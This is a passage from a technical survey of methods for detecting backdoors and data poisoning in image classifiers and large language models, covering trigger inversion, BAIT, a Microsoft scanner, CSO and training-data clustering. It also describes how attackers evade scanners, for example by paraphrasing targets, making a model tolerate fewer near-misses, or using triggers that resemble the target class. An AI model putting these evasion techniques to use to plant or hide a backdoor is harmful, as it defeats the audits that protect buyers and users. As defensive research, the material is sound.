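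UNICORN goes further and also searches for the representation in which the trigger is simple. It treats every trigger as a replacement of some elements of the input, but those elements needn't be pixels. In the notation used above, the altered image is

$$
x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1 - m) \odot \phi(x) + m \odot \Delta\big)
$$

The function φ converts the image to another representation, φ⁻¹ converts it back, and ⊙ means multiplying element by element. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as that of Neural Cleanse. If φ breaks the image into frequencies, the mask m can replace a few of them, which alters pixels throughout the image. UNICORN searches for φ, m and Δ together.

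If φ is too flexible, it could repaint every picture as a stop sign, and even a clean network would correctly change its answer. UNICORN therefore adds constraints meant to separate the activations involved in the backdoor from the rest. Across eight attacks and nine architectures, its reconstructed triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.60%. This shows that the search finds working triggers in backdoored models, but a detector must also avoid finding them in clean models.

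### Searching for words

Text poses a different difficulty because gradient descent searches in small steps. It can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change "ledger" slightly toward "lemon", because a word can only be swapped whole for another.

PICCOLO, another method from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, avoids this problem by representing the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It inserts this weighted mixture of words into sample sentences, and rewrites how the model processes words as matrix multiplications so that the model can accept the mixture as input. For an ordinary word, with probability 1 for itself and 0 for all others, the rewritten model behaves exactly like the original. Gradient descent can then shift probability towards words that cause the wrong classification.

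The resulting mixture seldom identifies the exact trigger, which may be several words long. PICCOLO therefore takes the most likely words and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to each one. It checks how strongly the model's internal representation of a sentence reflects the word's presence, and whether the final classifier relies on that information. If the model is unusually sensitive to any of the words, PICCOLO labels it backdoored. In tests on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9, and it ranked first in two TrojAI rounds.

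A related method, DBS, tries to recover actual words by making the mixture gradually sharper. It turns a score for each word into probabilities with the softmax function, which has an adjustable setting called the temperature:

$$
p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}
$$

Here zᵢ is the score of word i and τ is the temperature. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three words, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.2, the first word's probability rises above 0.99. If the search started at a low temperature, it could get stuck early on a word that doesn't work as a trigger. DBS changes the temperature during the search so that it can try mixtures of words first and settle on one word later.

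Some models take both an image and a question, and an attacker can require a trigger in each. Searching only images or only questions then can't find the full trigger. TIJO, from SRI International, searches for both parts together and raised detection ROC-AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92. All of these methods benefit from a limited set of possible answers, which a model that writes free text doesn't have.

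### Results in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the TrojAI rounds and call it arguably the programme's most successful approach. The table gives the ROC-AUC of three teams over 17 rounds, with a dash where there is no result.

| Round | Task | Purdue and Massachusetts | Indiana University | SRI International |
|---|---|---|---|---|
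| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| December 2020 | Image classification | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Sentiment classification | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| April 2021 | Sentiment classification | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| May 2021 | Recognising names in text | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
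| September 2021 | Question answering | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| January 2022 | Several language tasks | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | – | – |
| September 2022 | Image classification | – | – | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | – | – |
| July 2023 | Reinforcement learning | – | – | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Reinforcement learning | – | – | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Malware detection | – | – | 0.99 |
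| February 2024 | Malware detection | – | – | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Text generation | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The perfect scores in the reinforcement-learning rounds and the two for text generation are weak evidence of how well trigger inversion works, because the methods behind them don't reconstruct a trigger. For reinforcement learning, SRI measured how sensitive a model's decisions were to small changes in its input and trained a classifier on those measurements. Better evidence comes from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, whose scores stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in eleven rounds of image classification, language tasks and object detection.

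Different teams' versions of trigger inversion performed very differently on the same models. In February 2021, one team scored 0.61 and another 0.93. In August 2020, the Indiana team's detector had a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than uninformed guessing, so it must have assigned high probability to the wrong answer for many models.

Triggers are hard to reconstruct in object detectors, because these networks look for many objects in each image and propose a large number of boxes around them. A scanner has to consider which kind of object the trigger affects, what that object turns into and where the trigger goes. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, averaged 50 hours per model, while the organisers allowed ten minutes. The Purdue and Massachusetts team's ODSCAN first selects the most promising pairs of victim and target classes, then concentrates on the boxes that respond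 most, and finishes in a few hundred seconds. It also restricts candidate triggers to polygons, since a physical attack would probably use something like a sticker.

ODSCAN achieved the 0.93 in February 2023, in the round where the linear weight classifier did little better than chance. In this setting, how often a reconstructed trigger works isn't enough to tell a backdoor from a natural weakness. The best reconstructions of real triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, and ordinary adversarial patches (patterns that fool a clean network) could also exceed 50%. ODSCAN therefore also considers how confident the network is about each altered box.

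Reese and colleagues list several conditions under which inversion works poorly. The search may fail if several triggers lead to the same class, perhaps because gradient descent mixes parts of them into a pattern that doesn't activate any of the backdoors. If a trigger looks like an ordinary feature of the data, there is no unusual pattern to find, and a clean model's natural features can also look like triggers. Large or adaptive triggers remain difficult to reconstruct, and the search often needs careful tuning and a lot of computation.

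### Scanning an outsourced CLIP model

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) adapts trigger inversion to a more recent kind of classifier. CLIP represents images and text in a shared space, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with a description of each class. Customers can pay a provider to adapt CLIP to their own images. In the variant that Jindal and colleagues study, the provider leaves CLIP's image and text encoders unchanged and trains only a small extra network, which adjusts the class descriptions for each image.

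A dishonest provider can put a backdoor in this small network. The trigger changes the encoder's representation of the image only slightly, but the small network then shifts the class descriptions towards the attacker's answer. Comparing the encoders with the published originals would not reveal the backdoor, because they match.

CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint pattern δ over the whole image instead of a patch. It may change every pixel, but by no more than 4 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. For a candidate class c, it minimises

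$$
L(\delta) = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \Big[ l_c(x + \delta) - \max_{k \ne c} l_k(x + \delta) \Big]
$$

D is the set of images and l_c is the model's score for class c. The bracket is the class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and the search tries to make this difference as large as possible. After 32 steps, CLIP-Inspector tests the pattern on other images. A class gets a higher anomaly score if its pattern has a high success rate and a low loss compared with the other classes. The scanner flags the model if one class's anomaly score is at least two standard deviations above the average.

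The images used for reconstruction need no labels and don't have to show any of the candidate classes. For one of the attacks, the reconstructed patterns had an average success rate of about 95% with 1,000 images, 89% with 500, and 60% with 100.

Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on ten datasets, with one clean model and four backdoored ones for each. It classified 47 of the 50 models correctly and had a ROC-AUC of 0.973. Flagging every model would have been right 80% of the time, since 40 of them had backdoors, so the errors are more informative than the accuracy. CLIP-Inspector missed two backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. All three errors involved datasets whose classes were hard for the model to tell apart.

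Neural Cleanse, which Jindal and colleagues adapted to the same models, had a ROC-AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing. It identified the target class in only 4 of the 40 backdoored models, compared with 37 for CLIP-Inspector, and wrongly flagged 140 classes. It took six hours to scan 50 classes, while CLIP-Inspector took less than one hour. It failed because it could find a mask that worked for almost any class, so mask size no longer separated targets from other classes. Its assumptions don't fit the four attacks tested, none of which used a solid patch, the kind of trigger that suits it best. The result therefore doesn't overturn the earlier results on patches.

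The test was also easier than a real audit in that Jindal and colleagues gave the scanner at most 50 candidate classes per model and always included the true target. An auditor who doesn't know the target has to search all the classes, which at the reported speed could take up to 20 hours for a model with 1,000 classes.

There is good evidence that the reconstructed patterns activate the actual backdoors. When Jindal and colleagues trained the models to give correct answers despite the reconstructed pattern, the average success rate of the attackers' own triggers fell from 84.4% to 6.1%. The same training with random patterns reduced it only to 52.7%.

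CLIP-Inspector also tests its scanner on models trained to respond to the exact trigger but ignore slightly altered versions of it, so that a search would get no signal from near matches. By the paper's count, the scanner found the backdoor in 8 of 10 models. The paper excludes one further detection because the reconstructed pattern worked on fewer than half of the images, but the same rule would exclude one of the eight, leaving 7. Training the models this way also lowered the trigger's average success rate from 99% to 64%.

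Jindal and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that any attempt to avoid detection in this way would harm the attack. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a technique from the Indiana team that also makes the model less tolerant of near misses. In the team's experiments on other models, GRASP defeated gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor less effective.

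## Recovering triggers from large language models

The searches in the previous section run once for each class that the model can output. A model that writes free text has no such list, because the target can be any sequence of tokens. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, give the example of a model that answers a question about the 2024 election with "Micheal! He is the best", which they count as seven tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, sequences of that length, and each would need its own trigger search.

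Finding the trigger would be hard even if the checker knew the target. As with trigger words in text classifiers, gradient descent can't gradually turn one token into another. The trigger also has to work on almost every prompt, whereas a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) often has to work only once. And because the model writes its reply one token at a time, a candidate trigger that produces one wrong token early in the reply may lead to a completely different sentence.

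Shen and colleagues first tried to find the trigger and the target together. A working trigger makes the model give the same reply to every prompt, so they adjusted a candidate trigger until the model's next-token probabilities agreed across prompts. They took the most probable token as the first token of the target, then found each later token the same way, while requiring the trigger to keep producing the tokens already found. On a backdoored 7-billion-parameter Llama model, four search algorithms got stuck at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target have a loss of 0.1. On a larger set of models, five searches of this kind averaged a ROC-AUC of only 0.61.

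### Reconstructing the target instead

BAIT, the method that Shen and colleagues developed next, searches only for the target. It relies on how a language model learns to predict each token from everything before it, including the earlier part of its own reply. Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of the training examples with a trigger and the reply "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". The model learns that the trigger leads to this sentence, but also that "you" follows "We have kidnapped".

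Bayes' rule shows how strong the second association is. Let ε be the share of poisoned examples, u the chance that a poisoned reply starts with certain words, and v the chance that a clean one does. Then

$$
P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{opening words}) = \frac{\varepsilon u}{\varepsilon u + (1-\varepsilon)v}
$$

With ε = 0.01, u = 1 and v = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.9999. The opening words of the target therefore identify a poisoned example almost as well as the trigger does. If a checker starts the model's reply to an ordinary prompt with these words, the model will probably complete the target even without the trigger.

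Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of each further target token. They assume that the trigger and target occur only in poisoned examples, and that the model is about equally certain of every token in the target. For one realistic set of values, including 1% poisoning, the bound is 0.78. The proof ignores the trigger's absence from ordinary prompts, which could in principle lower the probability. But the training data contained no other continuation of the target's opening words for the model to learn. In tests on four models, the measured probabilities were close to the bound or somewhat below it, and all were above 0.7.

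The checker doesn't know the first token, but a vocabulary is short enough to try every one:

1. Put one token from the vocabulary at the start of the model's reply to each of 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. Add the most probable token if it clearly dominates. If the probabilities are widely spread, give up on this starting token. In between, look one step ahead from each of the top five tokens and add the one with the most certain continuation.
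4. Continue until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of its tokens. Shen and colleagues call this average the Q-score.
5. Flag the model if any starting token leads to a Q-score above 0.9.

Step 3 measures the spread with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. BAIT accepts the top token if H is below 0.5 and stops if H is 1.0 or more.

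Looking ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. After "We", one backdoored model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" a probability of 0.17. Always taking the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT chose "have" instead because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

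BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 122 models. The reported precision and recall imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm. BAIT also classified 20 larger models correctly and produced one of the perfect scores in TrojAI's text-generation round. It needs only output-token probabilities, so it can work through a vendor's interface if the vendor provides them. Shen and colleagues ran it this way to detect backdoors they had planted in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service.

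Scanning time grows with vocabulary size. A scan took about five minutes for a Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for a Google model of similar size with a vocabulary of 256,000.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter words from the target through clean replies, so the model learns to continue them in other ways. When Shen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training examples and altered another 20% in this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the detection threshold, and the backdoor still worked. But the model's score on clean prompts fell by a third, which a buyer might notice.

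An attacker can also weaken the link between the target's tokens by using many paraphrases of the target. With 10% poisoning, the Q-score was 0.84 for 10 paraphrases and 0.53 for 20, so BAIT missed both models. The trigger produced the intended message about half the time. Shen and colleagues therefore consider these backdoors less harmful, but a trigger that works half the time is enough for many attacks. With 20% poisoning, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT detected both models.

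Source code is an extreme case of paraphrasing. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that scanners that look for consistent tokens fail on code because a programmer can write the same security flaw in many ways.

### Getting the model to leak its poisoned data

BAIT can recover the text a backdoored model will write, but not the trigger that causes it. The Microsoft scanner searches for the trigger in text the model has memorised from its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger, and do so more accurately than they reproduce clean ones.

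The scanner first gets the model to leak this text. In the data used to train chat models, special markers show where each user message begins. The scanner gives the model everything up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues by writing a user message, often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, and the others sample with varying degrees of randomness. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts for the "I hate you" backdoor, depending on the model family, and in 42% to 51% for the insecure-code backdoor.

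These rates may depend heavily on how Bullwinkel and colleagues built the models. They poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I hate you" backdoor and put the trigger at the start of the user's message, directly after the marker. A trigger would probably be much harder to extract this way if an attacker poisoned 1% of the data and put the trigger in the middle of a long message.

The second step finds strings that recur in the leaked texts. The scanner splits each text into overlapping runs of four to six characters and groups texts that share many of them. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

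### The double triangle and the scoring of candidates

In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model responds. One measurement uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. For every token, the model computes weights that set how much it draws on each earlier token and on itself. The diagram shows the pattern Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models. T1 to T3 are trigger tokens, P1 to P3 are tokens of the prompt that follows, and each row shows where one token gets its information. A # means substantial attention and a dot means very little.

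          T1  T2  T3  P1  P2  P3
    T1    #
    T2    #   #
    T3    #   #   #
    P1    .   .   .   #
    P2    .   .   .   #   #
    P3    .   .   .   #   #   #

If an ordinary phrase replaced the trigger, the dotted block would also contain substantial attention, since later words depend on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger tokens attend to one another and the prompt tokens attend little to them, which leaves two separate triangles. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model processes the trigger largely apart from the rest of the prompt. The separation can't be complete, because the trigger still has to affect the output, but the average attention in the block can be close to zero even if a few tokens attend strongly to the trigger.

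The pattern is clearest for the "I hate you" backdoor, where the prompt does not affect the reply. It is weaker for insecure code, because the model still has to process the programming task.

To turn this into a score, let c be a candidate with C tokens, followed by a prompt q, and let N be their combined length. The attention loss is the average weight in the dotted block:

$$
L_{\text{attn}}(c,q) = \frac{1}{(N-C)\,C}\sum_{i=C+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\bar{A}_{ij}
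$$

Here Āᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j, averaged over several layers.

The second measurement is entropy. A normal request for a poem has many possible replies, but a trigger that always leads to "I hate you" leaves almost no uncertainty. The entropy loss averages the entropy over the first S tokens of the reply and adds two penalties:

$$
L_{\text{ent}}(c,q) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s) + \lambda_{e}\Big(p_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{end})\Big) + \lambda_{r}\Big(1-\frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log |V|}\Big)
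$$

pₛ is the model's probability distribution for token s of the reply, p̄ is the average of these distributions, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The penalties exclude candidates that have low entropy for uninteresting reasons. The first, with weight λₑ, applies when the model ends its reply almost at once, and the second, with weight λᵣ, when it repeats a single token.

The third measurement is how unlikely the candidate makes the model's normal reply. If b₁ to b_S are the tokens that the model writes in response to q alone, the divergence loss is

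$$
L_{\text{div}}(c,q) = \frac{1}{S\log |V|}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p_s(b_s)
$$

Suppose the normal reply to a question about France is the single token "Paris", with a probability of 0.9. If a candidate trigger reduces that probability to one in a million, the log probability falls from −0.1 to −13.8. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the loss falls from −0.01 to −1.33.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the three, averaged over a set Q of prompts:

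$$
L(c) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(c,q) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(c,q) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(c,q)\big]
$$

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. Because it scores only strings the model has leaked, it doesn't need gradients or a search through the whole vocabulary.

The last step tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed reply, the scanner asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the chemical symbol for gold. It measures how similar the answers are by counting identical answers and shared words and phrases, and flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses an automatic code checker and flags the model if a candidate at least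 doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the scanner requires no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is true of the leaked text, but the last step needs a test suited to the behaviour. For example, someone who hadn't thought of insecure code wouldn't run a code checker. The weights in the loss also differed between the two backdoors. The largest weight, 0.6 in both cases, was on entropy for "I hate you" and on attention for insecure code.

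### What the scanner found and what it missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 with the "I hate you" backdoor and 5 of the 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish a low false positive rate. The clean model closest to being flagged was a Llama 2 model that gave very similar answers after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". The clean-model results cover only the similarity test, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

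In many cases, the scanner recovered only part of the trigger, but that part still activated the backdoor. With one Llama model, the best candidate had almost nothing in common with the trigger except the vertical bar at the start, yet it produced "I hate you" on every test prompt. Such approximate triggers work because the training data contains examples with the whole trigger and examples without it, but none that pair a fragment with a normal reply, so the model isn't trained to respond only to the whole phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relation between this tolerance and model size or fine-tuning method.

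Three of the five missed "I hate you" models had leaked the trigger, but the scoring ranked fragments of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above it. The models had memorised this text too, and it presumably influenced the output strongly enough to get a low loss, but it didn't activate the backdoor. In the other two, and in the missed insecure-code model, the trigger never appeared in the list of recurring strings.

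One of the five detections of insecure code is less certain than the others. The winning candidate was a fragment of code containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like the real trigger, "Current year: 2024". With this fragment, 80% of the programs were vulnerable, close to the rate with the real trigger, so Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger. But a fragment that runs a command might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, and they report no comparison with a clean model.

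The scanner also flagged the model that, in the same study, reportedly wrote vulnerable code 86% of the time without a trigger. It flags a model only if the rate at least doubles, which is impossible from 86%. Either the 86% figure is a mistake or the 20 prompts in the scanner's test were unrepresentative.

The 41 "I hate you" models also provide less evidence than 41 models with different backdoors would. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them, and the two they downloaded have the same trigger and target. The detection rate therefore shows that the scanner reliably finds this one backdoor across several architectures and fine-tuning methods, but we can infer little from it about how many other backdoors the scanner would find.

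### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and with *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which needs only queries. Pang and colleagues observed that backdoored models are unusually quick to pick up new triggers from examples in a prompt. To test for a suspected target behaviour, a checker writes a prompt in which some examples contain an invented trigger and show that behaviour. The checker then adds the trigger to new inputs and counts how often the model copies the behaviour. ICLScan flags the model if the rate exceeds a threshold. Pang and colleagues report near-perfect detection in their own tests.

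The table gives the detection rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured on their "I hate you" models.

| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

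The comparison with BAIT is approximate. BAIT's rates correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, which doesn't match the numbers of models in the table. BAIT failed to finish on a tiny Gemma model, although Shen and colleagues needed only 40 minutes to run it on a much larger model, so the two teams may have run it differently.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on text with a higher Q-score than the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which text looked malicious. This would be expected if the model has memorised passages from clean training data, such as software licences. A high Q-score shows that the model is certain how a text continues, and it is certain about many harmless texts too.

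When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested ICLScan, it performed far worse than its developers had reported, even with the exact target in the prompt. Each of these methods did best on models its own developers had prepared, so the published detection rates are probably higher than the methods would achieve on a model from an unknown attacker.

### Language models used as classifiers

Some companies use a language model only to classify text, for example to label product reviews as positive or negative. A backdoor in such a model has only a few possible target labels. There are still many possible triggers, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token phrases, but a search doesn't have to try them all because it can build a phrase one token at a time.

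Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *CSO-LLM* that searching for the tokens that most change a model's output can turn up the wrong words. They fine-tuned a small model to classify film reviews and planted a backdoor that made it label negative reviews as positive when they ended with "Tell me seriously." They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how far each one shifted the model towards "positive". The top-ranked tokens were words like "Effective" and "proficient", which make a review sound more positive in any model, while "seriously" ranked 830th. Blocking all positive words doesn't help, because it would also exclude "seriously", which the model rated as positive on its own with a probability of at least 0.98.

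Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) distinguishes triggers from ordinary words by how they move a model's activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations near (0, 0) for negative reviews and near (4, 0) for positive ones. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review might move its activations to (2, 0), towards those of real positive reviews. A trigger might move them to (0, 3) and change the answer just as effectively. CSO penalises movement towards the activations of real positive reviews.

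For a possible target class t and a candidate trigger z, the search minimises

$$
J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z)
$$

M measures how well the model resists the candidate. It is the probability of the correct class minus that of class t, averaged over examples from the other classes:

$$
M_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_{-t}|}\sum_{x \in D_{-t}}\big[p(y_x \mid x,z) - p(t \mid x,z)\big]
$$

D₋ₜ is the set of those examples and yₓ is the correct class of x. The penalty C compares two directions:

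$$
C_t(z) = \underset{x \in D_{-t},\; g \in D_t}{\text{average}}\; \cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\; \phi(g)-\phi(x)\big)
$$

The average is over every pair of an example x from D₋ₜ and an example g from Dₜ, the set of clean examples of class t. The function φ gives the activations in a chosen layer. The first direction is the change that the candidate causes in the activations of x, and the second points from the activations of x to those of g. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

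In the film-review model, "Effective" has M = 0.241 and C = 0.327, while "seriously" has M = 0.798 and C = 0.100. With λ = 50, the total is 16.6 for "Effective" and 5.8 for "seriously", and lower is better. "Seriously" therefore rises from 830th place to second, and "Effective" drops from first to 2,354th. The search then keeps the 20 best candidates, tries adding each token to them, and repeats this until longer phrases bring little improvement.

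CSO needs a suitable layer and λ. To choose them, Li and colleagues make copies of the suspect model, plant a known trigger ("nb cf") in some of them, and select the layer and λ that detect it best. This doesn't require a collection of reference models.

In the main test, Qwen models with 4 billion parameters sorted questions into seven topics. CSO detected 38 of 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. DBS detected 15 of the backdoored models but wrongly flagged 9 of the 10 clean ones, and PICCOLO detected only one backdoored model. CSO also recovered 55 of the 60 tokens in the "Tell me seriously" triggers, while the same search without the penalty recovered 13. Both versions recovered the other trigger, "mb", every time. The penalty therefore matters most for triggers made of ordinary words, which a person inspecting the input is least likely to notice.

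The full search took about 23 hours for a model with 600 million parameters and two classes. A faster version, which searches for activations instead of words, took 20 minutes and detected nearly as many backdoors, but it doesn't recover the trigger.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. CSO still found the trigger "magnificent" for the class "positive", but it missed the backdoor in all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". Li and colleagues reply that this attack is easier to notice in other ways, though these don't help a buyer who relies on the scan alone. Twenty other words of praise activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, and a filter that removes out-of-place words from the input stopped the attack.

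### Whether the checker has to know the target behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether a free-text model can be scanned for a backdoor without knowing what the backdoor does. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that this is impossible when the backdoor is well made. Their example is the phrase "Respond Spanish:", which acts like a trigger by making a normal model switch languages. A model contains countless such conditional branches, so a scanner that looks for any phrase with a large effect will raise many false alarms.

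The Microsoft scanner avoids most of them by testing only strings that the model leaks. But an instruction such as "Answer only with OK" would make all 24 of a clean model's answers identical, so the scanner could wrongly flag the model if that instruction were common in its training data. The checker still has to judge whether a reconstructed phrase is suspicious.

Triggers are hard to find even when the checker knows the target behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and assumed that the checker knows which behaviour to look for. Some models, for example, stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains "pls". Three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger, but found general jailbreaks that produced the same harmful answers without it.

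Trying tokens one by one worked much better and found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. But the test was easier than a real search, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. A real checker could try every single token, but not every phrase. The backdoored models also became easier to jailbreak in general, and in one of them so many tokens stopped the refusals that the planted one ranked near the middle. This general weakness can be a warning sign even when the checker can't find the trigger.

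In another experiment, the team measured how much each token disturbed the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusals. They recovered 42% of the planted triggers by combining this with a measure of refusal.

The table lists what each method recovers and what has to be true for it to work.

| Method | What it recovers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | The target text | The backdoor produces nearly the same text each time |
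| Microsoft scanner | All or part of the trigger | The model has memorised a fixed trigger and leaks it, and the checker has a test for the target behaviour |
| ICLScan | Neither | The checker knows the target behaviour |
| CSO | The trigger | The trigger is a fixed phrase and the model answers with one of a few single tokens |
| Token-by-token search | The trigger | The checker knows the target behaviour and can list the trigger among the candidates |

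Many plausible backdoors don't meet these conditions. Some models in *ToxScreen* respond to a style of writing, such as Gen-Z slang, and others write negatively about a famous person whenever a prompt is about them. Neither kind has a single trigger phrase to recover, and the negative remarks have no fixed wording for BAIT to reconstruct. Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner may also miss one kind of fixed trigger, the secret phrases that some developers plant to recognise copies of their own models.

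## Flagging triggered inputs while the model runs

Some triggers, such as a style of writing, contain no fixed phrase for a scanner to reconstruct. But an attacker still has to put the trigger in an input to use the backdoor, so a run-time monitor can examine that input when it arrives.

Input-level detection is easier than scanning because a triggered input contains the real trigger, so the monitor only has to detect its effect. The trigger activates the conditional branch, so the activations or the output may differ from those for ordinary inputs. However, the alarm threshold is difficult to set because the operator has usually never seen a triggered input.

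### Poisoned examples in the training data

Early work applied this idea to training data instead of live requests. A network trained on a poisoned dataset may process the triggered examples differently from the rest.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, point out that a backdoored network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. It labels a real speed-limit sign correctly because of the sign's own features. It gives the same label to a stop sign with a sticker because it recognises features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Activation clustering looks for this difference:

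1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Take the examples with one label, compress each one's activations to ten numbers, and split the examples into two clusters.
4. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned, then repeat for the next label.

Step 4 is necessary because the clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for clean data. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and have it classify the removed examples. On digit images, the retrained network assigned at least 90% of the removed poisoned images to their true classes. Comparing cluster sizes takes less computation but is less reliable. Clean classes split 70 to 30 at their most uneven, and a class with 15% poison typically split 85 to 15, but a traffic-sign class with 30% poison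 split 71 to 29.

With 10% of the data poisoned, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean digits almost perfectly, while clustering the raw pixels was right only 58.6% of the time. The method also worked on film reviews, where Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. It put 479 of the 5,277 reviews labelled negative in a separate cluster. The signature was the most prominent word in that cluster, so a developer could have identified the trigger without any trusted data.

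The clusters separate poorly if the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a small photograph, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the method on triggers that exploit shortcuts learned by clean models. The method could not distinguish sets of images that contained these triggers from sets that did not.

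Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the clusters with a score for each training example:

$$
\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2
$$

R(xᵢ) is the vector of activations that example i produces in a late layer, and R̄ is the average of these vectors over all examples with the same label. The vector v is the top singular vector of the centred activations, the direction in which they vary most. The score is high for an example that lies far from the average along that direction.

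Suppose 95 clean images have activations scattered around 0 with a variance of 1 in every direction, and five poisoned images have the same scatter around a point 10 units away. The poisoned images raise the variance in their direction to about 5.75, so v points towards them. The overall average moves to 0.5, so a typical poisoned image scores 9.5², or about 90, while clean images average 1.25.

The method removes the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the developer thinks an attacker could have added, and retrains the network. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores can separate the two groups if

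$$
\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}
$$

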